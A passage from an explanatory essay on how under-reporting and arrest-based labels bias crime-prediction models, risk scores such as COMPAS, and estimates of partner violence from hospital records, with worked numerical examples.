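Unrelated training choices had effects of a similar size. When Wu trained the same network to classify tracts without first predicting a number of crimes, it scored 0.159 for violent crime in Austin, close to the reporting-rate model's 0.151 and well below the baseline's 0.201.

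More fundamentally, all of these scores treat recorded crime as the truth. Suppose crimes happen on 400 of 1,000 tract-days (one tract on one day), but the database records crime on only 200 of them. A model that flags exactly the right 400 has perfect recall but a precision of 50%, so its F1 score is 0.67. A model that flags only the 200 with records scores 1, although it misses half of the tract-days with crime. Wu recognises the problem and suggests that accuracy may have fallen because the model flagged tracts where crimes went unreported. That is possible, but badly wrong reporting rates would also reduce accuracy, so a lower F1 score is consistent with either explanation.

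Three of the four fairness measures also use recorded crime. A flagged tract with an unreported robbery counts as a false positive, so a successful correction should raise the measured false positive rate wherever reporting is low, as in the two-district example. The fourth measure, the share of residents living in flagged tracts, does not use recorded crime, but equal shares are the right goal only if true crime is equally common where each group lives.

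### Where the learned rate comes from

The four-city model uses no victimisation survey data. The records determine only the product of true crime and the reporting rate, so the model separates the two through the researchers' choice of variables for each. Poverty can affect the reporting rate but cannot directly affect predicted crime.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, study the statistical model behind this design, which treats recorded counts as a random share of unseen true counts. They show that the model alone is not enough to determine whether a variable is related to the number of events or to the reporting rate, and they use simulations to show the damage when an analyst chooses the wrong one. Poverty, for example, is plausibly related to both the number of crimes and the rate at which they are reported.

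Suppose a poor tract has 4 crimes a week, of which 50% are recorded, and a richer tract has 2, of which 60% are recorded. The database then contains 2 crimes a week from the poor tract and 1.2 from the richer one. If the tracts otherwise look alike, a model that allows poverty to affect only reporting must attribute the whole difference to a higher reporting rate in the poor tract. It could estimate reporting rates of 80% and 48%, which fit the records perfectly but imply 2.5 true crimes a week in each tract. This reduces the ratio between the tracts from 1.67 to 1, whereas the correct adjustment would have raised it to 2.

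In practice the tracts would not look alike, because the crime branch also uses the past 14 days of recorded crime. But that history has the same omissions as the labels. In the poor tract it shows about 2 crimes a week instead of 4, and the network can predict next week's records well by repeating that history and giving every tract the same reporting rate. Its estimate of "true crime" is then recorded crime multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't affect which tracts count as hot spots, because a hot spot is a tract that exceeds the city's average.

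The reporting branch helps in training only if adding poverty to the recent history improves predictions of future records. It probably does, because two weeks of records from one tract is a small sample. If poor tracts usually have more recorded crime, the learned reporting rate will tend to rise with poverty, and discarding the reporting branch will then lower the predictions for poor tracts.

### The direction of the correction

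The published results fit this account better than they fit a correction for under-reporting. Wu reports that the rank correlation between a tract's recorded violent crime and its number of Black residents ranges from 0.43 in Baltimore to 0.73 in Minneapolis, while the correlation for white residents is negative in all four cities. If victims in poor tracts report less, and these are often minority tracts, violence is even more concentrated there than in the records. A corrected model should then flag more minority residents relative to white ones. But Wu attributes the improvement in statistical parity to a smaller share of minority residents in flagged tracts.

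This could be right if victims in minority tracts report a larger share of crimes than victims elsewhere. In the 2023 national survey, Black victims reported a larger share of violence than white victims did. But the researchers chose poverty and unemployment because earlier studies linked them to less reporting. Either the network learned the opposite of what the researchers expected, or something other than reporting produced the improvement.

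The learned rates would show which, but Wu and Frias-Martinez do not publish them. A map of average rates by tract, or even the correlation between the learned rate and poverty, would be enough to check the direction. The dissertation proposes that city officials look at such a map when they choose a model.

Wu also calls the correlations between recorded crime and minority population "data bias", and observes that the reporting-rate model improves fairness most often where those correlations are strongest. Fairness improved in all 16 settings for Black residents and violent crime, compared with 11 of 16 for Asian residents. But such a correlation could come from real differences in violence, differences in reporting, or both. A method that simply removed the link between poverty and predicted crime would produce the same pattern.

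### The earlier study in Mexico

*Addressing Under-Reporting to Enhance Fairness and Accuracy in Mobility-based Crime Prediction* (Wu, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez, 2020) describes an earlier version of the idea that did use a survey. It models a year of crime in 1,379 Mexican municipalities. The model predicts true crime from how people gather in each municipality, again measured with phone data, and predicts the reporting rate for property crime from poverty and unemployment. Because the method is Bayesian, the researchers could start from an estimate of the reporting rate. They took it from Mexico's national victimisation survey, which found that about 88% of crimes went unreported.

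This study publishes its coefficients. For property crime,

log[c / (1 − c)] = 2.71 − 1.59 × log(poverty) + 0.18 × log(unemployment)

with both rates in per cent. Doubling the poverty rate cuts the odds that a crime reaches the records by two thirds. The paper gives the results for four municipalities:

| Municipality | Poverty rate | Recorded property crimes | Learned reporting rate | Estimated true crimes |
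|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guadalupe | 0.85% | 4,579 | 96% | 4,738 |
| Emiliano Zapata | 5.3% | 9 | 62% | 50 |
| Ziracuaretiro | 25.5% | 20 | 9% | 64 |
| Donato Guerra | 41.5% | 46 | 6% | 1,176 |

A reporting rate of 96% is hard to believe in a country where the average in the survey is 12%. At 12%, Guadalupe would have had about 38,000 property crimes instead of 4,738. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues apply the survey's 12% to their equation's constant without first measuring each variable as a distance from its mean. Stoner and colleagues do take that step, so their constant describes an average place. Wu and colleagues use the logarithms of poverty and unemployment, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so their constant describes a municipality with 1% poverty and 1% unemployment. Fitting the model to the data then moved the reporting rate for such a place from 12% to 94%, and nothing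 kept the national average at the survey's figure.

The correction narrowed the gap between rich and poor municipalities. The richest quarter averaged more property crimes than the rest, and the difference fell from 3.45 times the overall mean in the records to 1.84 times the mean in the corrected figures. These are total crimes, not crimes per head, so some of the gap may only reflect larger populations. The model also predicted recorded crime better than the alternatives, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for the best of them. But that result tests the product of the model's two parts and does not show whether the model divided it correctly.

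In Mexico, recorded crime was highest in rich places, so raising the figures for poor places narrowed the gap between groups. In the four US cities, recorded violence was highest in minority tracts, so raising the figures for poor tracts should have widened the gap. The researchers report greater fairness in both countries. A smaller gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that a correction for under-reporting has worked.

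### Newer methods

*A Graph-Prediction-Based Approach for Debiasing Underreported Data* (2023) also tries to separate true events from reporting, by assuming that places linked on a map or graph have similar reporting rates. Its successor, *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (Wu, Jiang and Xie, 2025; a different Wu), calls the method GROUD and extends it to over-reporting. GROUD estimates the true counts and reporting rates that best meet three aims: their product should match the records, reporting rates should change little between neighbours, and the logarithm of the true count should follow a linear formula in the area's features.

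The paper proves that this has a unique solution under a condition that amounts to leaving the constant out of the linear formula. With a constant, one could double every true count and halve every reporting rate without changing how well the solution meets any of the three aims. But leaving it out makes the level of the correction depend on how the analyst codes the features. If the only feature is the share of residents in poverty, an area with no poverty must have an expected log count of 0, or about one event. If the analyst enters the share not in poverty instead, an area where everyone is poor must have that count, and the estimates change although the information is the same. The assumption about neighbours also fails where a community on one side of a road has stopped calling the police and the other side has not.

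*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) supplements residents' reports of problems in a city with ratings from government inspections, which are sparse but do not depend on who complains. The ratings help the model learn how reporting varies with demographic features, and they provide a way to test it that does not rely on reports. For some types of problem, the model's ability to predict ratings came almost entirely from the ratings themselves rather than the reports. Inspectors cannot rate a street for burglary in the same way, so the nearest equivalent for crime is a victimisation survey.

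*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* divides 1.8 million records from Mexico City among 1,058 areas and flags unusual areas, but does not estimate missing crime. Its ranking of the areas barely changed when the researchers compared each one with more or fewer similar areas, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. However, an area may stand out because of a market or a bus station rather than under-reporting. A city could use the ranking to decide where to survey residents first.

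### Adding a survey, then a penalty

A developer could anchor the four-city model by requiring its predictions to agree with a survey. The simplest requirement is

total recorded crime / total predicted true crime = surveyed reporting rate

This fixes the overall reporting rate and would have ruled out a rate near 96% for most of Mexico's crime, but it does not determine how reporting differs between places. Suppose a survey finds a combined total of 2,000 burglaries in two districts whose records show 600 and 300. These figures fit reporting rates of 60% and 30% (1,000 true burglaries in each district), 45% in both (1,333 and 667), or 40% and 60% (1,500 and 500). A separate survey total for each district would determine which rates are right.

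No American survey is large enough to supply totals by tract, but totals for larger groups of tracts would help. A researcher could use the national survey's restricted files to estimate one reporting rate for poor tracts and another for the rest, then require the learned rates to average to those figures. This still assumes that poor tracts in Baltimore resemble poor tracts elsewhere, but the direction of the correction would no longer depend on the model alone. Stoner and colleagues found in simulations that a moderately wrong starting belief about the average reporting rate did little harm unless the analyst was too confident in it. They also found that adding some places with complete counts reduced uncertainty more than tightening that belief did.

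Once the reporting rates have an anchor, the developer can apply the fairness penalty to predicted true crime instead of predicted recorded crime. The developer should estimate the rates first and hold them fixed while training with the penalty. If the network learns the rates while the penalty is active, it can reduce the penalty without changing its fit to the records, by raising the reporting rate in minority tracts and so lowering predicted true crime there. With 600 and 300 recorded burglaries in two districts, a penalty on the gap would push the estimates towards equality whether district B really had 1,000 burglaries or 2,000.

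To show that such a model works, a study would have to compare it with the plain model, the penalty alone and the correction alone, at several penalty weights. It would also need an outcome that depends less on reporting, such as victimisation measured in a survey that was not used to train the model.

A developer can test the learned reporting rates without a new survey. The developer takes a crime that victims usually report, such as vehicle theft, and deletes a known share of its records from both the labels and the 14-day history, deleting more in some tracts than in others. If the learned reporting rates do not match the deletions, there is little reason to trust them for crimes that nobody recorded.

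## Arrests as labels in risk scores for individuals

The models described so far predict where crime will happen. Courts in most American states use scores that predict which people will commit it, to help decide whom to detain before trial and how long a sentence to impose. These scores are meant to predict new offences, but the recorded label is usually a new arrest within a fixed period, such as two years.

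A victimisation survey is a poor source of correction factors for arrest labels, because it measures how often victims report crimes, while the label records whether a particular person was arrested. An offence leads to an arrest only if someone reports it, an officer records it, and the police then identify and catch the offender. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found that about half of the violent incidents in police files had led to an arrest. If victims report 48% of violent crimes, then at most about 24% lead to an arrest, and the correction factor is above 4, compared with about 2 when based on the reporting rate alone.

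The survey also publishes reporting rates by the victim's race, not the offender's. In the police files, 43% of robberies by Black offenders had white victims, so the reporting rate for Black victims would be wrong for many Black suspects.

People also differ in how often they offend. If each offence carries a 10% chance of arrest, someone who commits ten offences has a 65% chance of a positive label (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for someone who commits one. Reporting therefore varies within a group even if the police treat everyone alike.

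Wrongful arrests add the opposite error, because they label people who did not reoffend as reoffenders. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest half of them. A risk score flags 70% of those who reoffend and 10% of those who do not. If police also arrest 2% of those who do not reoffend in one group and 5% in the other, the measured true positive rates are 0.65 and 0.59, although the true rate is 0.70 in both. An equal opportunity penalty would then penalise the model for a gap produced by the wrongful arrests.

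### Hidden reoffending and the COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Using rearrest as the outcome, it found a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Critics used the same outcome and answered that COMPAS was calibrated, because Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates.

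Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova asked how much hidden reoffending it would take to overturn such findings. They write α for the share of a group who reoffended without an arrest. To simplify the main analysis, they assume that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants, so α can stand for the extra hidden share among white defendants. They make no assumption about which white defendants these are. If α₁ is the part of α that the score flagged, then

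true FPR = (share flagged but not rearrested − α₁) / (share not rearrested − α)

Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants. At the measured error rates for white defendants, which are a false positive rate of 23% and a miss rate of 48%, COMPAS flags about 14 of the other 60 and misses about 19 of the 40. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculate that an α of 0.12 would make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. With 12 hidden reoffenders, the true rates depend on how many of the 12 the score flagged:

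| Hidden reoffenders flagged | True false positive rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% |
| 52%, as among recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% |
| All | 4% | 37% |

Some commentators had attributed the groups' unequal error rates to unequal rates of reoffending. In the real data, however, if the groups reoffended at equal rates, the gaps in error rates would be larger than those measured for most values of α₁. At the threshold ProPublica used, no arrangement of hidden reoffenders would make both error rates equal across the groups.

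The critics' defence is more fragile. With an α of 0.04, COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test of calibration, depending on who the hidden reoffenders were. With an α of 0.07, it would fail whoever they were. If police rearrest 40% of white defendants, those values correspond to reporting rates of 91% and 85% for that group, compared with 100% for Black defendants. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. That distribution is contrived, but 30 were enough even when at most about a tenth of white reoffenders at any score could be hidden.

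A score can also look biased only because some reoffending never leads to an arrest. The same researchers built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated the rearrest risk of white offenders. The bias would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders, who would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate might therefore introduce a bias against Black offenders.

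One of their experiments supports using fairness methods on arrest data. They trained two models to equalise error rates on the recorded labels and compared them with an ordinary logistic regression and with COMPAS at a higher threshold. All four flagged about 30% of defendants. For the two fairness methods, some arrangement of hidden reoffenders would equalise the true error rates if α were above 0.08. For logistic regression and COMPAS, no arrangement did so at any α up to 0.2. The result shows only that the true error rates could be equal, since nobody knows which arrangement is the real one.

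### Which violent offenders the police arrest

Developers often treat arrests for violence as the least biased label, because police have less discretion over serious crimes and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this assumption on about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The data came from the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police forces send the FBI details of each incident, including the offender's race.

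| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates, which were lower for Black offenders than for white offenders, comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each city, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Across the 16 states, the average gap for simple assault within a state was 6 percentage points, compared with 13 overall.

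Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less with investigations. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute. A regression on the details of each incident did not settle which of these explanations hold, because the estimated effect of the offender's race varied in size and even sign with the victim's race and the type of police district.

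These arrest rates cover only the crimes that police know about. Multiplying them by the 2023 survey's reporting rates for Black and white victims gives about 23% for both groups, so the differences in reporting and arrest would cancel out. The 2024 survey gives 21% for Black offenders and 27% for white ones. The sign of a racial correction for violent crime therefore depends on the survey year. Both calculations assume that victims and offenders are of the same race, and they combine data from different years and places.

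The offender's race in an unsolved case comes from a victim's or witness's description, which may be mistaken or false. The study also must exclude incidents in which nobody could describe the offender, and those are harder to solve. When the researchers kept all incidents in the 16 states, the arrest rate for murder fell to 58%. The files count most Hispanic people as white, include some wrongful arrests, and may omit cases that particular forces choose not to submit. They contain no identifier for offenders, so they cannot be used to measure what share of people who reoffend are arrested.

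Differences in arrest rates between offences matter as much as those between races. A score that predicts any violent rearrest will underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because only about a quarter of recorded rapes lead to an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults.

### Offences that no victim reports

Drug use and drunk driving usually have no victim to report them. Police find these offences mainly by looking for them, and an officer who finds one may make an arrest, issue a fine or give a warning. Victimisation surveys do not cover such crimes, so researchers have used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people about their own behaviour.

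In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used that survey to check police records in Oakland, California. They created a synthetic population that matched the city's residents, estimated the number of drug users in each map square, and compared the estimates with drug crimes in police records. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas.

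They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate for white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs about equally often. PredPol's defenders objected that the company does not predict drug crime. HRDAG replied that the study used drug crime because an independent measure of it exists.

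A more serious objection is that the map shows where users live rather than where they take or buy drugs. HRDAG answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. The estimates also rely on national patterns of use and count users rather than offences. These weaknesses could explain a modest mismatch between the maps, but they are unlikely to explain a 200-fold concentration of arrests.

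Researchers can also use victimisation surveys to examine risk scores for individuals. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) calculated four published risk scores for each of 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas. They first compared Black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest history. They then added simulated offences that had not led to arrest, and compared Black and white people with similar histories of offending, including those offences.

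To simulate the hidden offences, they estimated an arrest rate for each type of crime and each group defined by age, sex and race. They used the drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving, and the victimisation survey for violence and property crime. They then divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate to estimate its total offences, and distributed the hidden offences at random within the group, giving more to people already arrested for the same crime. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than similar white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

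| Score | Similar arrest history | Similar simulated crime history |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The direction of this result follows largely from the method. If police arrest Black drug users more often than white ones, a Black person will on average have more arrests than a white person with the same number of offences, and the scores count arrests. The useful finding is the size of the difference, which stayed fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues varied how they distributed the hidden crimes. But they applied national arrest rates to one Texas county, and they tested only larger racial gaps in arrest rates, whereas a full sensitivity analysis would also test smaller ones. Their results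 for Hispanic people changed too much with the assumptions to support a conclusion, partly because the victimisation survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for this group.

The evidence suggests that arrests overstate offending by Black people relative to white people for drug crime, but may understate it for recorded robberies and assaults. A single correction factor for each race would be wrong for at least one of these types of crime.

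### Patrols that create their own evidence

When police record crimes they find through their own searches, an algorithm that directs them affects its own future training data. Lum and Isaac simulated this in Oakland by raising recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it already targeted.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the process with an urn. One officer patrols two areas, A and B, and the urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. With probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B, the officer finds a crime and adds another ball of that area's colour. If x is the share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball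 is red is

xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B]

When the two areas have equal crime rates, this chance is x. The share has no tendency to move towards one half, and its long-run value is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. Both districts in the opening example really had 1,000 burglaries. If the urn starts with that example's figures of 600 and 300, District A's long-run share of patrols will almost certainly be between 64% and 70%, so years of new data would not correct the original error.

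When the crime rates differ, subtracting x from the expression above gives the expected direction of change:

x(1 − x)(λ_A − λ_B) / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B]

This has the same sign as λ_A − λ_B until x reaches 0 or 1. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B should get about 52% of patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, residents report crime at those same rates, and reports and discoveries have equal weight, A's share of patrols settles at 18% instead of the correct 25%. But if A and B have the same crime and discovery rates and A's residents report twice as often as B's, A gets two thirds of the patrols in the long run.

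Ensign and colleagues show that giving less weight to discoveries in areas that officers visit often, before the model receives the data, can prevent the runaway loop. If each discovery counts as one divided by the chance that the officer went there, area A adds an average of λ_A a day however often officers patrol it. This correction still assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate.

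A risk score could create a similar loop if courts order closer supervision for people with high scores, since supervision uncovers offences that would otherwise stay hidden. Courts also don't learn how the people they keep in custody would have behaved if released.

### When an extra predictor makes the score worse

A developer who cannot correct the label can still limit the harm from its errors through the choice of predictors. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that including everything that improves the prediction, as is usually advised, can make predictions of the true outcome worse. In the simplest case, with a linear model, a predictor has this effect if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively related to the recorded label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse.

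Suppose the same 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods offend every year. Police arrest 60% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 30% in the other. Among people with no arrest last year, 9% are offenders in the first neighbourhood and 15% in the second, because heavy policing leaves fewer offenders without a record. These two groups' chances of arrest this year are 5.5% and 4.5%. A model that includes neighbourhood as an input therefore gives the higher score to the group with the lower true risk. Without that input, it would give both groups the same score.

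The researchers also used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and a second on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model identified simulated offenders better when people in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and the larger model did better when they offended sufficiently more. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so choosing predictors raises the same identification problem as choosing the correction factor.

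The true outcome is easier to measure in medicine. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which understate the needs of Black patients who have less access to treatment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs and tested them on whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model that used only 128 measures of current health identified more of these patients than the one that added past costs and demographics (150 predictors in total). It also selected more Black patients at every programme size.

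### Correct the label, change it, publish a range or build no score

Correction is most likely to work for violent crimes that have an identifiable victim and good local records. For simple assault, a developer in Tennessee could weight each arrest by 3.8 in Memphis and 1.9 in Nashville. Since Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each city, this would remove much of the recorded disparity without a separate factor for each race. The developer would still need to know how many crimes victims reported in each city and how offences were spread across people. Surveys of offenders can help show how offences were spread, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues note that most of these surveys cover young people in a few places.

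Estimating unrecorded reoffending from arrest data alone works badly. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova applied two versions of Elkan and Noto's method to the COMPAS data. With the same type of model, one version gave an estimate of 13% for the share of white reoffenders missing from the arrest data and the other gave 55%, which imply correction factors of 1.15 and 2.2.

A low arrest rate may also mean that many reports were unfounded. Han, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, found that policing in New Orleans appeared biased against white people. They suggest that the public made too many 911 calls about minority residents, which lowered the share of calls that led to police action. Their method assumes that race and offending are unrelated after accounting for a person's circumstances, which is hard to verify. Unfounded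 reports would still change the correction needed. Suppose police make arrests in 56 of 100 reports about white suspects and 42 of 100 about Black suspects. If 25 of the reports about Black suspects were unfounded, the arrest rate for real crimes would be 56% in both groups, and a larger correction factor for Black suspects would be a mistake.

Arrest patterns also change over time. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* trained models on an older generation and tested them on a younger one with fewer arrests. Even with prior arrests among the predictors, the calibration slopes were 0.6 and 0.74, where 1 would be correct. Arrest data alone cannot show how much of the decline in arrests came from less crime and how much from less policing.

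Switching to a label that depends less on police discretion avoids the need for a correction. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* defends violent convictions as a measure of criminal history, citing research that found problems with past arrests but not with past violent convictions. Zilka and colleagues similarly recommend giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession. Convictions exclude some wrongful arrests, but they also miss some true offences that led to arrest, and they still reflect the differences between Memphis and Nashville. A court could instead predict missed court dates, which it observes directly. That label is far more complete, but it does not measure danger to the public.

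Publishing a range requires no survey, and it can show that a conclusion such as the one about Pennsylvania depends on a small difference in arrest rates. But the range may be too wide to guide a decision. COMPAS has a measured AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but with an α of 0.12 the true value could be anywhere from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.84. Further assumptions narrow the range, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces the COMPAS bounds with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security. A range can help a county decide whether to adopt a score, but a judge still has to decide what to do with a single number for each defendant.

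The remaining option is not to build the score. Supporters of this option can argue that a score with an unverifiable label makes police decisions look objective, and that its benefits are uncertain. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia in which judges' adoption of a risk score changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and which found no evidence of a change in racial disparities in sentencing. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* responds that without scores, decisions may be less accurate, more biased and less transparent. That is a strong argument for a transparent score based on serious violence, but a much weaker one for a score that counts drug arrests, because predicting where police look for drugs would improve that score's results when it is tested against later arrests.

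## Partner violence in hospital records and complaints in New York City: estimating reporting without a survey

No victimisation survey covers fallen trees or undiagnosed cancers, and the four-city crime model showed how little we can learn from the records alone about who reports. Emma Pierson, Nikhil Garg and their co-authors have developed three methods that use other information: patients' symptoms, repeated complaints about the same problem, and a known total for the population. Without a survey, each method has to rely on an assumption.

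### Symptoms and partner violence

Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, cite an estimate that doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases of partner violence, and that this share varies between racial groups. Their method, PURPLE, estimates how many times as common the violence is in one group as in another, without knowing either group's diagnosis rate. It is a form of positive and unlabelled learning, and it makes three assumptions. Every recorded case is genuine, reporting is constant within a group, and women with the same symptoms are equally likely to be victims whichever group they belong to. With x for a patient's symptoms, it follows that

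P(S = 1 | x, g) = P(Y = 1 | x) × c_g

PURPLE fits the first factor as a logistic regression and the second as one number per group. Because the records settle only their product, the regression estimates k × P(Y = 1 | x), where k is unknown. But k is the same for every patient, so it cancels when one group's average is divided by the other's:

true rate in B / true rate in A = average of k × P(Y = 1 | x) in B / average of k × P(Y = 1 | x) in A

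Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 women from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 20% of women with facial injuries and 2% of other women are victims. Doctors record half of the cases in group A and a quarter in group B.

| | Women | True cases | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, facial injury | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| A, no facial injury | 9,000 | 180 | 90 |
| B, facial injury | 3,000 | 600 | 150 |
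| B, no facial injury | 7,000 | 140 | 35 |

The database records 190 cases in A and 185 in B, but the true numbers are 380 and 740. Within each group, women with facial injuries have ten times the recorded rate of other women, so we can give each of them a score of 10 and every other woman a score of 1. The average score is then 1.9 in A and 3.7 in B. The ratio of these averages, calculated without either group's diagnosis rate, is 3.7/1.9 = 1.95, which matches the ratio of true cases, 740/380.

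Shanmugam and colleagues tested PURPLE on real hospital records to which they added simulated conditions, so they knew the correct ratios. PURPLE stayed accurate across four sets of symptoms, while some earlier methods gave ratios more than four times too high. Those methods, like Elkan and Noto's estimate of c, need some cases that can be identified with near certainty from their features, and partner violence has no such cases.

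They then applied it to adult women's visits in two collections of emergency records. MIMIC-IV covers 293,297 visits to one Boston-area hospital, and NEDS is a national sample from 2019 with 15.4 million visits by adult women. They represented symptoms with all the diagnosis codes from a visit except, in NEDS, those that define partner violence. The table compares each group with all other patients for whom the data were available.

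| Group | NEDS | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid (insurance for people with low incomes) | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| On Medicare (mainly for people aged 65 or over) | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Not legally married | | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| White | 0.82 ± 0.02 | |
| Poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | |
| Richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | |

The ± figures are standard deviations across five random train-test splits of the same data, so they understate the full uncertainty. They also don't account for errors in the assumptions. The Medicare comparison is the most vulnerable to such errors, because a bruised face is more likely to come from a fall in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that, among patients with the same features, the chance of partner violence depends on age.

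After the correction for under-reporting, estimated partner violence fell as income rose, while the uncorrected records showed no consistent relationship with income. The corrected result is encouraging because it matches earlier research. However, one of the earlier studies the paper cites is a report by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs a victimisation survey, so the evidence supporting this survey-free method may not be fully independent of such surveys.

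The assumption that every recorded case is genuine also needs checking. The preprint, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), lists suspected adult abuse and abuse by a mother or father among the codes that count as a positive label, so some recorded cases may not be partner violence. In simulations for the published version, PURPLE became somewhat less accurate as the share of false cases among the recorded ones rose from zero to 20%.

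### When symptoms mean different things, or severe cases are easier to spot

Shanmugam and colleagues prove that PURPLE underestimates how much more common violence is in one group than in another if the same symptoms indicate violence more strongly, by a constant factor, in the group with more violence. They conclude that when PURPLE estimates that a group is disproportionately affected, policymakers can be confident that it is.

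That conclusion does not follow from the proof. Suppose 50% of A's injured women and 5% of its other women are victims, and B is as before. A then has 950 true cases to B's 740. If doctors record 20% of the cases in A, the database will be identical to the one in the table, and PURPLE will still estimate that violence is 1.95 times as common in B. This understates A's relative prevalence, at 0.51 instead of 1.28, which is consistent with the proof, but the ranking of the two groups is wrong. The guarantee is therefore useful only to someone who already knows which group has the higher prevalence.

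To check the assumptions, the paper suggests testing whether a more flexible model predicts the recorded diagnoses better, and whether PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates match the recorded ones in each group. Neither test would catch this error, because PURPLE fits these records perfectly.

A similar problem arises if doctors record severe cases more often. Suppose that, in both groups, doctors are twice as likely to recognise violence when the victim has a facial injury. They record 60% of injured victims and 30% of other victims in A, and 30% and 15% in B. Injured women now have 20 times the recorded rate of other women instead of 10. The average scores become 2.9 and 6.7, and the estimated ratio rises from 1.95 to 2.31. Easier diagnosis appears as higher risk in PURPLE's estimates, which overstate B's share of the violence because B has more injured women. The model again fits the records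 perfectly and passes both checks.

The checks can help if severity affects recording in only one group. If doctors in A record half of all cases but those in B record 40% of victims with facial injuries and 10% of others, these injuries raise the recorded rate tenfold in A and fortyfold in B. PURPLE has to use the same factor for both groups, so a more flexible model would fit better. In the paper's simulation, recording depended on a symptom in the same way in both groups, and the errors were small but grew as that dependence strengthened.

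More recent screening models still depend on who comes forward. HealthDay's *Multimodal AI Model Can Predict Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) describes one that Gu and colleagues trained on 673 women who had experienced partner violence and 4,169 control patients. The 673 women had sought help at a hospital's domestic abuse centre. If women in some groups seldom go to such a centre, the model has few examples of how violence against them appears in medical records.

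### Repeated complaints about the same tree

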